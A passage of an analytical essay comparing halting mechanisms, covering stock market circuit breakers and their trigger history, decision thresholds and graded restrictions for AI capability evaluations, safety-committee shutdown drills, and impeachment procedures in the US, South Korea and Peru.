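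Both systems were running when the main system prepared for the next day. Staff noticed the overlap overnight and shut down the backup, but they did not realise that stray data from it had spread to the main system. The data made it appear that 2,824 stocks had already held their opening auctions, so the main system skipped those auctions at 9:30 a.m. At 9:48 a.m. NYSE announced that its status was normal. It did not discover the missing auctions until 10:09 a.m., because it had no procedure for checking that they had taken place. More than 4,000 trades had to be cancelled, and NYSE paid a $9 million penalty, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits NYSE with $9M penalty over 2023 opening auction failure*. NYSE settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

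Although this was not a circuit-breaker failure, reopening after a halt also depends on auctions. The maintenance caused the fault, which is a risk of any test on live equipment. After a test, someone should confirm that everything is back in its normal state, and a person who did not run it should decide whether a failed check has been resolved.

Frequent real use can partly replace testing. South Korea's exchange stopped trading for 20 minutes on 13 July 2026 after its main index fell by more than 8%. It was the country's seventh such halt of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). With a halt about every four weeks, serious faults are unlikely to stay hidden for long. Brazil's exchange has to rely more on tests. Its 30-minute halt on 26 October 2026 was the first since the pandemic, according to O Dia's *B3 aciona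 'circuit breaker' e suspende negociações por 30 minutos* (2026).

### What a drill can test in a human institution

A board or safety committee can also develop dormant faults. For example, a director might change phone numbers, or the only engineer who can shut off a system might leave the company. Nobody knows how often such faults arise, so a board cannot use the formula to calculate its probability of failure. But the formula's logic still applies, because these faults accumulate unnoticed until someone checks.

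Suppose the chair of a company's safety committee calls an unannounced drill on a Sunday evening. The secretary tries to reach every member, which tests the contact list. If the quorum is four of the six members and only three answer within two hours, the committee could not have acted that night. The company's lawyers then produce the draft order and check it against the current bylaws. For a removal, they would also need a draft appointing an interim successor.

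Next, an engineer uses the real login details to stop a test copy of the system. This would help check the shutdown capability that some proposed AI laws would require. Finally, the committee restarts the copy, and may discover that nobody has decided who can authorise a restart or what evidence they would need.

The committee can use the exchanges' experience from 2019 before it runs any drill. If each member separately writes down what would happen the morning after a halt, differences between their answers will show where the plan is incomplete.

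A drill cannot show whether the committee's members would vote for a real halt, because in a drill no investor threatens to sue and no colleague stands to lose a job. The SEC similarly noted that it is difficult to replicate how traders would behave in an actual halt. The difficulty is greater for a committee, which has to decide to act, while a circuit breaker trips automatically. A drill would have found nothing wrong with the letters that went unsigned during Ronald Reagan's surgery in 1981.

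It is also hard to build acceptance of a halt through tests. Despite years of testing, several members of the industry task force reviewing the circuit breaker doubted after the halt on 9 March 2020 that stopping trading so soon after the opening made sense. According to the Working Group, they changed their minds as more halts followed because people had become familiar with the mechanism.

The best evidence available that people would be willing to order a halt is therefore how they have handled smaller decisions in which they had something to lose. A committee that has delayed a profitable launch because a safety test was unfinished has shown that it will give up revenue for safety, which a drill cannot show. A perfect drill record should not reassure anyone if the committee has approved every launch on schedule, even when its own staff objected.

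## Choosing what sets off a halt

With a fixed numerical trigger, a halt doesn't depend on a committee being willing to order it. But someone has to choose the number in advance, and US exchanges have changed their trading-halt triggers three times since 1988.

### A number or an official

Before 1988, US markets had no plan for halting together. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%, and by the middle of the next day several options and futures exchanges had suspended trading without coordinating. John D. Hawke, Jr., the Treasury's under secretary for domestic finance, told a Senate subcommittee in 1998 that unplanned halts like these can put more pressure on the markets that stay open. A presidential task force had concluded in 1988 that a bad enough crash would stop trading anyway, so it was better to plan the halt.

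A fixed trigger works faster than officials who have to confer, everyone can prepare for it, and there is nobody to lobby on the day. Pressure and inertia can still affect which threshold is chosen and whether it is updated. In May 1988 a group of federal agencies advised reviewing the triggers at least quarterly, but according to Hawke the exchanges did not raise them until January 1997.

Officials can respond to dangers that a rule's designers did not foresee and that a trigger based only on a stock index could miss. In the flash crash of May 2010, the Dow's fall was just short of the 10% then needed for a halt, so trading continued while some stocks sold for a penny. An official could in principle have halted trading, but prices recovered within minutes, probably before anyone could have made that decision.

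A published number is also easier to game. People who know it can act just before it is reached, or stay just below it. Officials are harder to predict, but that gives people a reason to lobby them and to act on rumours about what they will do.

### How likely the danger has to be

Anyone who sets a trigger has to balance two possible mistakes. A false halt is stopping when there was no sufficient danger, and a missed halt is failing to stop when there was. Let F be the cost of a false halt, M the extra harm from a missed one, and p the probability that the danger is real. Halting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because it is a mistake only if there is no danger. Carrying on has an expected cost of p × M. Halting is therefore the better choice when p × M > (1 − p) × F, or:

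p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a missed halt and a false one would do equal harm, a halt is justified only when the danger is more likely than not. If a missed halt would do 99 times as much harm as a false one, a probability of danger above 1% is enough.

Estimating p is harder than it looks when danger is rare. Suppose a safety committee reviews AI models and 1 in 1,000 reviews involves a danger. Its test catches 95% of dangers and raises a false alarm in 2% of safe cases. In 100,000 reviews there are 100 dangers, and the test catches 95 of them. It also raises 1,998 false alarms among the 99,900 safe cases. Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms are real, so the chance of danger after an alarm is about 4.5%.

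A committee that halted at every alarm would order about 21 false halts for each justified one, so halting is worthwhile only if a missed halt does more than about 21 times as much harm as a false one. The same test is much more informative when it raises no alarm, since the chance of danger is then only about 1 in 20,000.

The probability of danger that justifies a halt also depends on who bears the costs. Suppose a false halt would cost a developer $100 million in delayed sales, while a missed one would do $10 billion of harm, of which the developer would pay $1 billion. If all the harm is counted, a halt is justified when the probability of danger exceeds about 1%. A developer that counted only its own losses would wait until the probability reached about 9%. If an alarm indicated a 4.5% chance of danger, the public would want a halt but the developer would not. This is a strong reason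 to fix the trigger beforehand or to give the decision to someone who would not lose money from a halt.

### How US exchanges revised their triggers

The table shows the market falls required to trigger US trading halts over the years, taken from the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group's history. The percentages in brackets are what the point levels equalled when the exchanges adopted them.

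| Approved | First level | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | 250 Dow points (12%) | 400 Dow points (19%) | None |
| January 1997 | 350 Dow points (5.4%) | 550 Dow points (8.5%) | None |
| April 1998 | 10% of the Dow | 20% of the Dow | 30% of the Dow |
| May 2012 | 7% of the S&P 500 | 13% of the S&P 500 | 20% of the S&P 500 |

By July 1996, share prices had risen so much that the 250-point trigger equaled only 4.5% of the Dow. That share fell to 4.1% as the market kept climbing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Urges Markets to Ease Circuit Breakers*. The exchanges raised the trigger levels in January 1997, but left them far below the original percentages.

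On 27 October 1997 the Dow fell 350 points, and trading stopped from 2:36 to 3:06 p.m. The fall was 4.54%. The market had fallen that much on 11 earlier days since 1945. Within 24 minutes of trading resuming, the Dow was down 550 points, which closed the market for the day. Prices rose 4.7% the next day.

SEC staff interviewed the most active trading firms for the SEC's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998). All the firms thought the 350-point trigger was too low, and most had waited out the half-hour halt. None of the traders thought closing the market early was justified. One firm lost more than $1 million because it could not close out an options position in time.

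The exchanges switched to percentages in April 1998 and recalculated the point equivalents every quarter. Those levels were too high for the flash crash to trigger a halt, so the 2012 rule lowered them. It also replaced the Dow, which covers 30 companies, with the broader S&P 500, and required the exchanges to recalculate the levels every day.

The 1998 and 2012 revisions each corrected a mistake that the preceding sharp fall had exposed. The Working Group admitted that nobody could set the levels with "surgical precision", but thought experience supported the current ones. The S&P 500 fell 7% below its previous close on only 16 days between 1962 and the group's 2021 report, including the four halt days of March 2020.

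Percentages stopped the triggers from drifting, but a large fall is still only indirect evidence that a market has stopped working. Prices may be falling because of real news, in which case a halt delays a necessary adjustment. Winkelmann (2025) describes this as a drawback of simple, transparent rules. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, found no obvious signs of dysfunction as the market approached the trigger in March 2020. According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Chen recommends looking for direct evidence of disorderly trading. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes halting trading when volatility, rather than price, passes a set level.

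These measures might fit the danger better, but traders would find them harder to follow. Anyone can check whether an index has fallen 7%, but calling a market "disorderly" is a judgement that traders could dispute afterwards.

### China's four-day experiment

China introduced its own circuit breaker at the start of 2016, after a turbulent year for its stock market. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended trading for the day.

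The index reached both levels on 4 January, the first trading day. It hit the 7% level seven minutes after the 15-minute halt ended. It reached both levels again on 7 January, and the market closed after 13 minutes of trading, according to Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016). The regulator suspended the rule that night.

The levels were much too tight for such a volatile market. They would have suspended trading 20 times in the previous summer alone, according to *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016) by BOFIT, a Bank of Finland research institute. They were also only two percentage points apart, so once trading resumed after the first halt, a small further fall was enough to close the market.

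Deng Ge, a spokesman for the regulator, said that "the negative effect of the mechanism outweighed its positive effect" (Fortune, *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout*, 2016). He denied that the rule was the main cause of the slump. His denial is plausible, because a six-month ban on share sales by major shareholders was expiring and investors expected a wave of selling. But *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to news.

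### The magnet effect

Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it, and their selling can trigger the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a model in which this happens without any panic. Two groups of investors disagree about how fast a stock's dividend will grow. When nothing can halt trading, the price is an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by their wealth. The optimists borrow to buy extra shares, knowing they can sell if bad news arrives.

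Investors cannot sell shares to pay off debt while a halt has closed the market. An optimist who still owed money when the market closed could be ruined by bad news before it reopened, so optimists sell enough shares to clear their debts before the halt is triggered. The pessimists have to buy those shares, and they will do so only at a price they consider fair. The price at the trigger therefore depends entirely on the pessimists' view, even if they hold little of the market's wealth. Optimists expect this and start selling earlier, which makes prices more volatile and a halt more likely.

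If the model is right, price records from before a halt rule existed understate how often the rule will stop trading, and regulators who rely on them may set the trigger too tight. Even the estimate of 20 halts in one Chinese summer would be too low.

The published version, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), adds a test using trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. It measures how far the market was from the nearest trigger at each moment. As the market neared a trigger, trading increased, further falls became more likely and volatility rose at an accelerating rate. This fits the model, though markets also tend to be turbulent after a large fall for reasons unrelated to a halt.

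The authors also became less critical of halts. Their 2017 draft concluded that halts leave investors worse off. By 2023, according to an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), they thought halts do harm when people trade mainly to share risk but can help when much of the trading is irrational speculation.

In the model in *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024), investors sell early for a different reason. They fear that a shock will soon force everyone to sell, and they want to sell first. A well-placed halt can prevent some of this wasteful selling. But a very tight trigger limits how much an early seller can lose, which encourages more investors to sell early.

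*Circuit breakers and market quality*, a 2022 paper from the World Federation of Exchanges, reached a more favourable conclusion. It studied the March 2020 halts using stocks near the cutoff for inclusion in the S&P 500. On average, returns stabilised and selling pressure eased after trading resumed. Traders had also held back from aggressive trading just before the halts, the opposite of what a magnet effect would produce. The Federation is the exchanges' own industry group, and its chief executive used the findings to argue that the US rule was well designed.

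Its results still deserve some weight, because Li and Yao (2023), in *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, reached a similar overall conclusion from outside the industry. They found that volatility rose immediately after trading resumed, but that the halts attracted buyers for the stocks that had fallen most. There is much less evidence about how traders behaved before the halts, because three of the four came so soon after the market opened that traders had little time to rush or hold back.

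These studies conflict partly because they look at different kinds of halt. In the model by Chen and colleagues, the market stays closed for the rest of the day, as it did after the second trigger in 1997 and the 7% trigger in China. In 1997, stocks fell ten times as fast in the last 24 minutes of trading as they had that morning, and almost all the firms said the approaching close had driven prices down. SEC staff thought this was possible but could not prove it from one event.

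The evidence for a magnet effect is weaker for short pauses. In 1997 the Dow came within seven points of the 350-point trigger at 1:59 p.m. and then recovered about 70 points, which a strong magnet effect should have prevented. On 11 March 2020 the S&P 500 fell 6.07% but did not reach the 7% trigger. Traders have less reason to flee a halt that will be over in 15 minutes. They may not be as calm near the 20% trigger, which closes the US market for the day. The Working Group had no data on that and drew no conclusion.

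### Milder steps before a full halt

South Korea tries a milder measure before stopping all trading. Its "sidecar" temporarily restricts program trading, in which computers place orders for many stocks at once. Full halts follow if the main index, the KOSPI, falls by 8%, 15% or 20%, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). The first two halts last 20 minutes, and the third closes the market. An 8% fall must last a minute to trigger a halt, so a momentary error in the index should not stop trading.

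Both measures were used heavily in 2026. By 26 June the KOSPI's circuit breaker had tripped 11 times in its history, five of them that year, according to Herald Business' *5 of 11 all-time circuit breakers triggered in 2026 alone* (2026). The exchange ordered its tenth halt of the year on 6 November, after fears about spending on AI data centres hit technology shares, according to The Korea Herald's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

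The KOSPI had also set off 43 sidecars by the end of July, compared with 26 during the 2008 financial crisis. *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) reports that stocks often kept falling until a full halt followed. Sidecars may still help, since most of the 43 did not lead to a full halt, but nobody knows how many would have done so without the restriction.

A mild step can also become so common that people no longer take it as a warning. In the 1990s the New York Stock Exchange restricted certain computerised trades whenever the Dow moved 50 points. Hawke complained that by 1998 this was happening "more times than there are trading days".

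### Thresholds for AI models

A capability threshold, such as OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyberattack skills, is useful as a trigger only if someone can tell when a model has reached it. This is harder than checking the S&P 500, which has a single value every second, because a model's measured ability depends on which tasks the testers choose, what tools they give the model and how hard they try to get its best performance.

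Chance also affects test scores. Suppose the rule is to halt if a model can complete half of all tasks of some dangerous kind, and testers try it on 100 of them. A model with a true success rate of 55% will still score below 50 about 13% of the time. If the testers allowed for this by halting at a score of 39 or more, they would miss a model with a true rate of 50% only about 1% of the time. But they would also halt a model with a true rate of 40%, which is under the limit, about 62% of the time. Where to set the threshold depends on F and M, as before.

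Developers can also anticipate the trigger, and they have more control over it than traders do. No ordinary trader can move the S&P 500 by 7%, but a developer that runs its own tests can choose easier ones, try less hard to bring out a model's abilities, or delay testing until after a launch. Outside testers who choose the tasks and dates would make this harder. A developer could also hurry to release a model before a new threshold applies, much as traders rush to sell before a halt. To prevent that, the threshold has to apply during training and internal use as well as at release.

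A threshold can become outdated, like the Dow's point levels. A limit on the amount of computing used in training, for example, will miss a growing number of dangerous models as developers learn to get the same ability from less computing. A fixed review date would help, as long as someone has a duty to act on the review. The advice to review the stock market triggers every quarter had little effect for almost nine years.

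Graded steps suit AI well because a single alarm is weak evidence. A developer that would lose $100 million from a false halt and $1 billion from a missed one should halt only if the chance of danger is above 9%. After one alarm the chance is 4.5%, too low for a full halt. But suppose that limiting the model to a few testers for a week would cost $5 million and prevent four fifths of the harm if the danger were real. The expected saving is 4.5% of $800 million, or about $36 million, which is well above the cost of the restriction.

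During that week, a separate team runs a second test that is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently. If the second test also raises an alarm, the chance of danger rises to about 69%, which easily justifies a full halt. If it doesn't, the chance falls to about 0.2% and the developer can lift the restriction. But requiring two alarms catches only about 90% of dangers instead of 95%. Real tests also tend to make some of the same mistakes, so a second alarm would usually be weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

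The stock market cases suggest spacing the steps far enough apart that the first does not make the last almost inevitable, as it did in China. They also suggest giving each pause a purpose, such as repeating a test, since most firms in 1997 just waited. The first step should immediately block whatever the developer would otherwise be tempted to rush, above all publishing the weights, which cannot be undone.

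A fixed score could set off that first restriction automatically, and a committee could then decide by a deadline whether to order the full halt. If the restriction stays in place until the committee decides, managers who want to launch the model have a reason to give the committee the evidence it needs.

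## Impeachment: grounds, voting thresholds and the role of courts

Interim restrictions can apply to people as well as AI models. A South Korean president loses all official powers as soon as the legislature votes to impeach, and regains them only if a court rejects the charges. A US president keeps every power until the Senate convicts, and it has never convicted a president. Both countries require a two-thirds vote, but they also differ in who judges the charges and who takes over after a removal.

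### The US procedure

The House of Representatives impeaches by a simple majority, so a party that controls it can accuse a president without the other party's votes. The Senate then holds a trial, at which the chief justice presides if the accused is the president. If two thirds of the senators present vote to convict a president, the vice president serves out the term. A convicted president cannot appeal, because the Supreme Court declines to review the Senate's verdicts.

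The House vote puts the charges on record, but the president keeps the office and all its powers. The Senate can then block removal by declining to hold a trial, since it has no formal duty to act on the charges (Ohnesorge 2025, *Impeachment and the Constitution*). In April 2024 it dismissed the charges against Alejandro Mayorkas, the homeland security secretary, without a trial. If the Senate does hold a trial, just over a third of the senators can acquit without giving reasons.

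The House impeached Andrew Johnson in 1868, Bill Clinton in 1998 and Donald Trump in 2019 and 2021. The Senate acquitted all three men, Johnson by a single vote. It has removed only eight officials, all of them federal judges.

The US Constitution permits impeachment for "treason, bribery, or other high crimes and misdemeanors". At the 1787 convention that drafted it, George Mason wanted to add "maladministration". James Madison objected that the word was too vague, so Mason proposed "high crimes and misdemeanors" instead. Most American scholars think this phrase covers grave abuses of power that are not crimes, but presidents' defenders have usually insisted on a crime, and have largely prevailed. Ohnesorge proposes borrowing a standard from company law, under which directors owe duties of loyalty and care. A president who sold favours would breach the duty of loyalty, and one who ignored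 an emergency would breach the duty of care.

### The South Korean procedure

South Korea's National Assembly has one chamber of 300 members. A majority must propose a president's impeachment, and 200 must approve it. Impeaching a minister, prosecutor or judge takes 151 votes. The official must have "violated the Constitution or other Acts in the performance of official duties", according to the translation in *You're Fired* by Yoo, a judicial officer at the Constitutional Court. Incompetence and crimes committed before taking office are therefore not grounds for impeachment. Ohnesorge thinks this is too narrow because the Constitutional Court, faced with an intolerable president who had broken no law, would be tempted to stretch the law until its ruling lost credibility.

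The prime minister takes over as soon as the Assembly impeaches a president. The Constitutional Court then hears evidence and publishes its reasons, and at least six of its nine justices must vote for removal. If they do, the country elects a new president within 60 days.

The court makes a removal more credible, but it is also another stage at which the removal can stall. When the case against President Yoon Suk Yeol arrived in December 2024, the court had only six justices, because the parties in the Assembly had not filled the other three seats. The normal quorum is seven. An earlier ruling suggested that six justices could decide the case, but then a single dissent would have kept Yoon in office.

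Removal takes six votes however many justices are sitting, so an empty seat has the same effect as a vote against removal. If each justice independently had an 80% chance of voting for removal, a full court of nine would remove the president about 91% of the time, a court of eight about 80%, and a court of six about 26%. Real justices' votes are not independent, because they hear the same evidence and try to persuade each other, but vacancies still help the accused.

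Some members of Yoon's party argued that a prime minister serving as acting president could not appoint justices. Han Duck-soo, the acting president, declined to fill the vacant seats, and the Assembly impeached him too. His replacement, the finance minister Choi Sang-mok, appointed two justices, which brought the court to eight.

### What 210 attempts show

Three American legal scholars collected the removal rules in national constitutions as of 2017 and counted attempts to remove heads of state from 1990 to 2018. They found at least 210 impeachment proposals against 128 heads of state in 61 countries. Legislatures passed 22 of these, and 10 ended in removal. Nine other leaders left before the process finished. Attempts were concentrated in a few countries, with 25 in Ukraine, 17 in Nigeria and 13 in South Korea.

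The table shows the grounds that constitutions allow. Many list more than one, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Ground for removal | All 149 constitutions with a removal procedure | 68 presidential and semi-presidential democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes | 59% | 63% |
| Violating the constitution | 46% | 28% |
| Incapacity | 37% | 28% |
| Treason | 34% | 28% |
| General dissatisfaction | 13% | 10% |
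| Other | 19% | 15% |

Two thirds is the most common legislative threshold, and 61 constitutions require a court or constitutional council to approve removal. Among presidential and semi-presidential constitutions that specify what follows a removal, 51 of 69 provide for a new election within a short period. The US practice of letting a deputy finish the term is less common.

The scholars also checked whether removals damage democracy. They compared each country's score on the Polity index, which runs from −10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy), two years before and two years after the removal. Six of the ten scores did not change. Venezuela's fell by one point and Madagascar's by two, while Paraguay's rose by one and Peru's by eight. All nine countries (Brazil removed two presidents) scored as democracies afterwards. Failed attempts also did little damage, with one clear exception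 in the Central African Republic.

The scholars warn against reading cause and effect into these figures. The cases are few, and the rules affect both how presidents behave and how readily legislators try to remove them, so nobody can isolate the effect of the rules. Peru's gain came from the collapse of Alberto Fujimori's autocratic government, and his removal was only part of that collapse.

The other nine removals took place in democracies. Even if each had carried a one-in-five chance of ending democracy, there would have been about a 13% chance that all nine democracies survived. The two-year window is also short. Venezuela's closed in 1995, three years before voters elected Hugo Chávez. The data are good evidence that removing a president does not usually wreck a democracy, but they cannot rule out a smaller or slower harm.

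### Bad actors and political resets

The same scholars distinguish two purposes of impeachment. In the "bad actor" model, impeachment removes a leader who has committed serious wrongdoing, and all other problems are left to elections. In the "political reset" model, it ends a crisis in which a president has lost so much support that the government can no longer function. They think most successful removals were at least partly resets, and they cautiously approve of this use. *Removal of Presidents* (Abebe 2022), a guide for people drafting constitutions, also treats it as legitimate.

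They suggest that US impeachment may do badly by the standards of both models, because it has never removed a president, yet members of Congress routinely use it to harass presidents. Between Watergate and 2020, Jimmy Carter was the only president not to face an impeachment motion.

Clinton's acquittal is weak evidence for this conclusion. The House accused him of lying under oath and obstructing justice over a sexual relationship, but he stayed popular and could still govern. There was no crisis for his removal to resolve, and the Senate had good reason to leave him in office. Trump's first acquittal, in February 2020, fits the same pattern, since his party backed him almost unanimously.

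Donald Trump's second trial better supports this criticism of impeachment. The House impeached him on 13 January 2021 for inciting the attack on the Capitol a week earlier. His term ended on 20 January, and the Senate did not vote until 13 February, when it could only have barred him from future office. Fifty-seven senators voted to convict, ten short of the required two-thirds, and many who voted to acquit argued that the Senate could not try a former president. Impeachment is meant to remove dangerous presidents, but the process took longer than the week he had left in office. But Richard Nixon's resignation in 1974 shows that the threat of conviction can force a president out when his own party deserts him.

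How many deserters it takes depends on more than the two-thirds rule. If T votes are required, the opposition holds O seats and the president's side holds P, the share of the president's side that must defect is:

(T − O) ÷ P

The table applies this to five votes. It counts everyone outside the president's party as opposition.

| Vote | Defectors needed | Share of president's side | Defectors found |
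|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton, 1999 | 12 of 45 | 27% | 0 |
| Trump, 2020 | 20 of 53 | 38% | 1 |
| Trump, 2021 | 17 of 50 | 34% | 7 |
| Park Geun-hye, 2016 | 28 of 128 | 22% | at least 62 |
| Yoon Suk Yeol, 2024 | 8 of 108 | 7% | at least 12 |

Each vote required a two-thirds majority, but Yoon's opponents needed only one in 14 of his party's members, while Trump's needed more than one in three. American parties have also become more disciplined. The votes in both Trump trials fell almost entirely along party lines, according to the Fordham International Law Journal's *Bring the Judges to the Trial*. A president's party can block removal with 34 loyal senators, whatever the evidence.

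The scholars would read "high crimes and misdemeanors" broadly enough to permit resets. Madison's objection to "maladministration" applies to this reading, because a president removable for poor performance would serve at the Senate's pleasure. The supermajority requirement partly answers that objection, since a hostile majority would still have to win over some of the president's allies. Abebe adds that there is no evidence that vague grounds have made proceedings more frequent.

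Politicians can get around a supermajority requirement. In 1997 Ecuador's Congress lacked the two-thirds majority it needed to impeach President Abdalá Bucaram, so it voted 44 to 34 to declare him mentally incapacitated, which took only a simple majority. He was eccentric, but not incapacitated by any reasonable definition. Ecuador had seven presidents between 1997 and 2007, and none served a full term.

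Very strict removal rules can be just as dangerous. In Honduras in 2009, only the Supreme Court could remove a president, and only for a crime. President Manuel Zelaya had lost the support of most politicians, including many in his own party, but Congress could not lawfully remove him. The heads of the armed forces put him on a plane to Costa Rica.

### Roh, Park and Yoon

In March 2004 South Korea's Assembly impeached President Roh Moo-hyun, chiefly for publicly favouring a party before an election. The Constitutional Court reinstated him two months later, the first time any court had reinstated a president impeached by a legislature, according to *Impeachment Article* (2005). By then voters had given Roh's party a narrow majority in the Assembly.

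In the *Impeachment of the President (Roh Moo-hyun) Case* (2004), the Constitutional Court of Korea agreed that Roh had broken the law. But the statute governing the court requires a "valid ground" for removal, which the court interpreted as a grave violation. A violation is grave enough if removal is necessary to repair the constitutional order. Kim, in *Korean Constitutional Court and Constitutionalism in Political Dynamics*, describes the test as a strategic move by the court. It let the justices find that a president had broken the law without removing him, and it left them to decide which violations were grave enough for removal.

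Park Geun-hye failed that test in 2017. She had let a private confidante, Choi Soon-sil, influence government decisions and extract money from large companies. Hundreds of thousands of people protested, and about half of Park's own party voted to impeach her. The court accepted only some of the charges, which made its ruling harder to dismiss as political. For example, it refused to remove her over her response to a ferry disaster that had killed hundreds of schoolchildren.

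Yoon declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent soldiers to the Assembly. Members climbed fences to get in and voted within hours to end martial law. The first attempt to impeach him failed on 7 December because his party boycotted the vote, but a second passed a week later with 204 votes. Huq (2024) argued in *South Korea's impeachment battle is democracy in action* that removing Yoon would set an example for other democracies.

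Yoon argued that the opposition had abused its powers, especially impeachment, and that he had declared martial law as a warning. The court partly agreed about the abuse. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling on the "President Yoon Seok-yeol Impeachment Case"*, the Assembly had introduced 22 impeachment motions against officials since Yoon took office, which raised concerns that it was using them to pressure the government. But this did not justify martial law, since only two of those cases were still pending when he declared it and he could have relied on the court to reject bad ones.

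All eight justices of South Korea's Constitutional Court voted to remove President Yoon on 4 April 2025. I-CONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon for Abusing Emergency Power* reports that the presidential office lowered its flag 20 minutes later. Hong, a South Korean judge, suggests in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* that the justices sought unanimity to persuade a divided public.

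The ruling took 111 days, compared with 63 for Roh and 91 for Park. It came shortly before two justices were due to retire on 18 April, which would have left the court with six again.

Holding a new election after a removal is supposed to discourage opportunistic impeachments, because the accusers cannot be sure who will win. The evidence from South Korea is mixed. Voters punished Roh's accusers at the 2004 election, but the main opposition party won the presidency after both successful removals. Its candidate in 2025, Lee Jae Myung, was also facing criminal charges, and a sitting president is immune from most prosecutions. However, US-style succession by the vice president can discourage even justified removals. Ohnesorge notes that if Republicans had removed Clinton, his vice president, Al Gore, would have been the incumbent in the 2000 election.

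### When the accusation is the penalty

The opposition's motions against lesser officials show how a removal power can be used as a weapon even when it removes nobody. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Reflecting on the Eighth Dismissal of an Impeachment Petition*, a column critical of the opposition, the Democratic Party introduced 29 motions against 23 officials in about two years. There had been only 21 in the Assembly's previous 74 years. Thirteen of the 29 passed, and the court rejected the first eight it decided.

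The first of these targets was the interior minister, Lee Sang-min, whom the Assembly impeached in February 2023 over a crowd crush that killed 159 people in Seoul. All nine justices voted to reinstate him, but by then he had been out of office for 167 days (Korea Pro, *South Korean Constitutional Court's verdict on interior minister's impeachment*, 2023). In December 2024 the Assembly impeached the head of the state audit board and three prosecutors, in votes that the governing party boycotted (The Korea Times, 2024). The court took 98 days to reinstate them, again unanimously. Some of the paperwork was careless, and one charge concerned a prosecutor's conduct at a press conference he had not attended.

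A party gains from filing an impeachment motion when the benefit of removal, weighted by its probability, plus any benefit from suspending the accused, exceeds the political damage of making the accusation. In the United States the accused stays in office during the proceedings, so the party gains nothing from suspension. In South Korea a bare majority could suspend an official for months, so a motion with no chance in court could still be worthwhile.

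The court removed only two of the 13 officials: Yoon and the police chief, Cho Ji-ho, who had sent officers to keep members out of the Assembly on the night of martial law. The ruling on Cho took 371 days, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Constitutional Court Unanimously Dismisses Commissioner Cho Jiho 9-0*. The other 11 returned to their posts or were cleared to do so. The court worked well as a filter, but it could not restore the time lost while cases were pending.

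The lower threshold for ministers also led to a dispute over impeaching an acting president. The Assembly impeached Han, who held that role, by 192 votes to none, reasoning that he was still a prime minister and 151 votes were enough. His supporters argued that 200 were needed because he had a president's powers. The court reinstated him in March 2025, after 87 days. Five justices voted to reject the charges, one to remove him, and two to dismiss the case without ruling on the charges, according to Asia News Network's *Constitutional Court dismisses impeachment of South Korean PM Han Duck-soo* (2025).

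The Democratic Party now holds both the presidency and the Assembly. In November 2026 it said it would seek a vote by the end of December to impeach Cho Hee-dae, the chief justice of the Supreme Court, which is separate from the Constitutional Court. Its complaints include the Supreme Court's handling of President Lee's own election-law case, according to Bahk (2026) in *Ruling party outlines grounds to impeach chief justice*. Cho would be the first chief justice to face an impeachment trial, according to Ji (2026) in *Ruling party seeks year-end vote to send chief justice to first-ever impeachment*.

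Critics say this threatens judicial independence. The reset model gives them an argument, because a president who has lost all support may be unable to govern, while a judge can decide cases without popular support. The scholars who favour broad grounds for removing presidents want narrower ones for judges, tied to serious crimes. South Korea applies the same legal standard to both and requires fewer votes to impeach a judge than a president.

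### Peru's "moral incapacity"

Peru has removed presidents far more often. Its constitution lets Congress declare the presidency vacant because of the president's "permanent moral incapacity", a phrase the constitution does not define. Under the rules that applied to the removals described here, a declaration needed 87 votes in the 130-member Congress, just over two thirds, and no court had to confirm it.

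Peru's Congress used the "moral incapacity" clause against Fujimori in 2000, after he had fled to Japan. President Pedro Pablo Kuczynski resigned in March 2018 just before a removal vote he expected to lose. In November 2020 Congress removed Martín Vizcarra over bribery allegations that no court had yet tested. The head of Congress, Manuel Merino, replaced him and resigned within a week, after two people died in protests. The Constitutional Tribunal declined to define "moral incapacity" that month.

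Peru's Congress removed Pedro Castillo in December 2022, hours after he tried to dissolve it, and Dina Boluarte in October 2025. Her successor, José Jerí, was president because he headed Congress, so in February 2026 members removed him with a vote of censure, which needed only a simple majority. As in Ecuador, legislators avoided the supermajority requirement. José María Balcázar then became Peru's eighth president in ten years.

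The vague wording is only part of the explanation. A two-thirds threshold is hard to reach when the president's party holds at least a third of the seats, but Vizcarra had no party in Congress, so his opponents needed no defectors. There was also no vice president left, which made the head of Congress next in line. Congress therefore accused the president, judged him and supplied his replacement. Castillo's removal was easy to justify because he had tried to shut down the legislature. But Congress uses the power so often that removal no longer shows that a case is exceptional, and presidents have reason to spend their time counting votes in Congress.

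### What each safeguard costs

Having one body accuse and another judge is the best protection against a removal that serves only one faction. South Korea's court rejected 11 weak or doubtful cases and gave the strong ones a legitimacy that the Assembly alone could not have given them. But factions then fight over the judges, and can leave seats empty, as in 2024, or try to fill them with allies. In The Gambia, a tribunal investigates first and the legislature votes afterwards. Members can then rely on an independent finding, but they can still keep a president whom the tribunal has found guilty.

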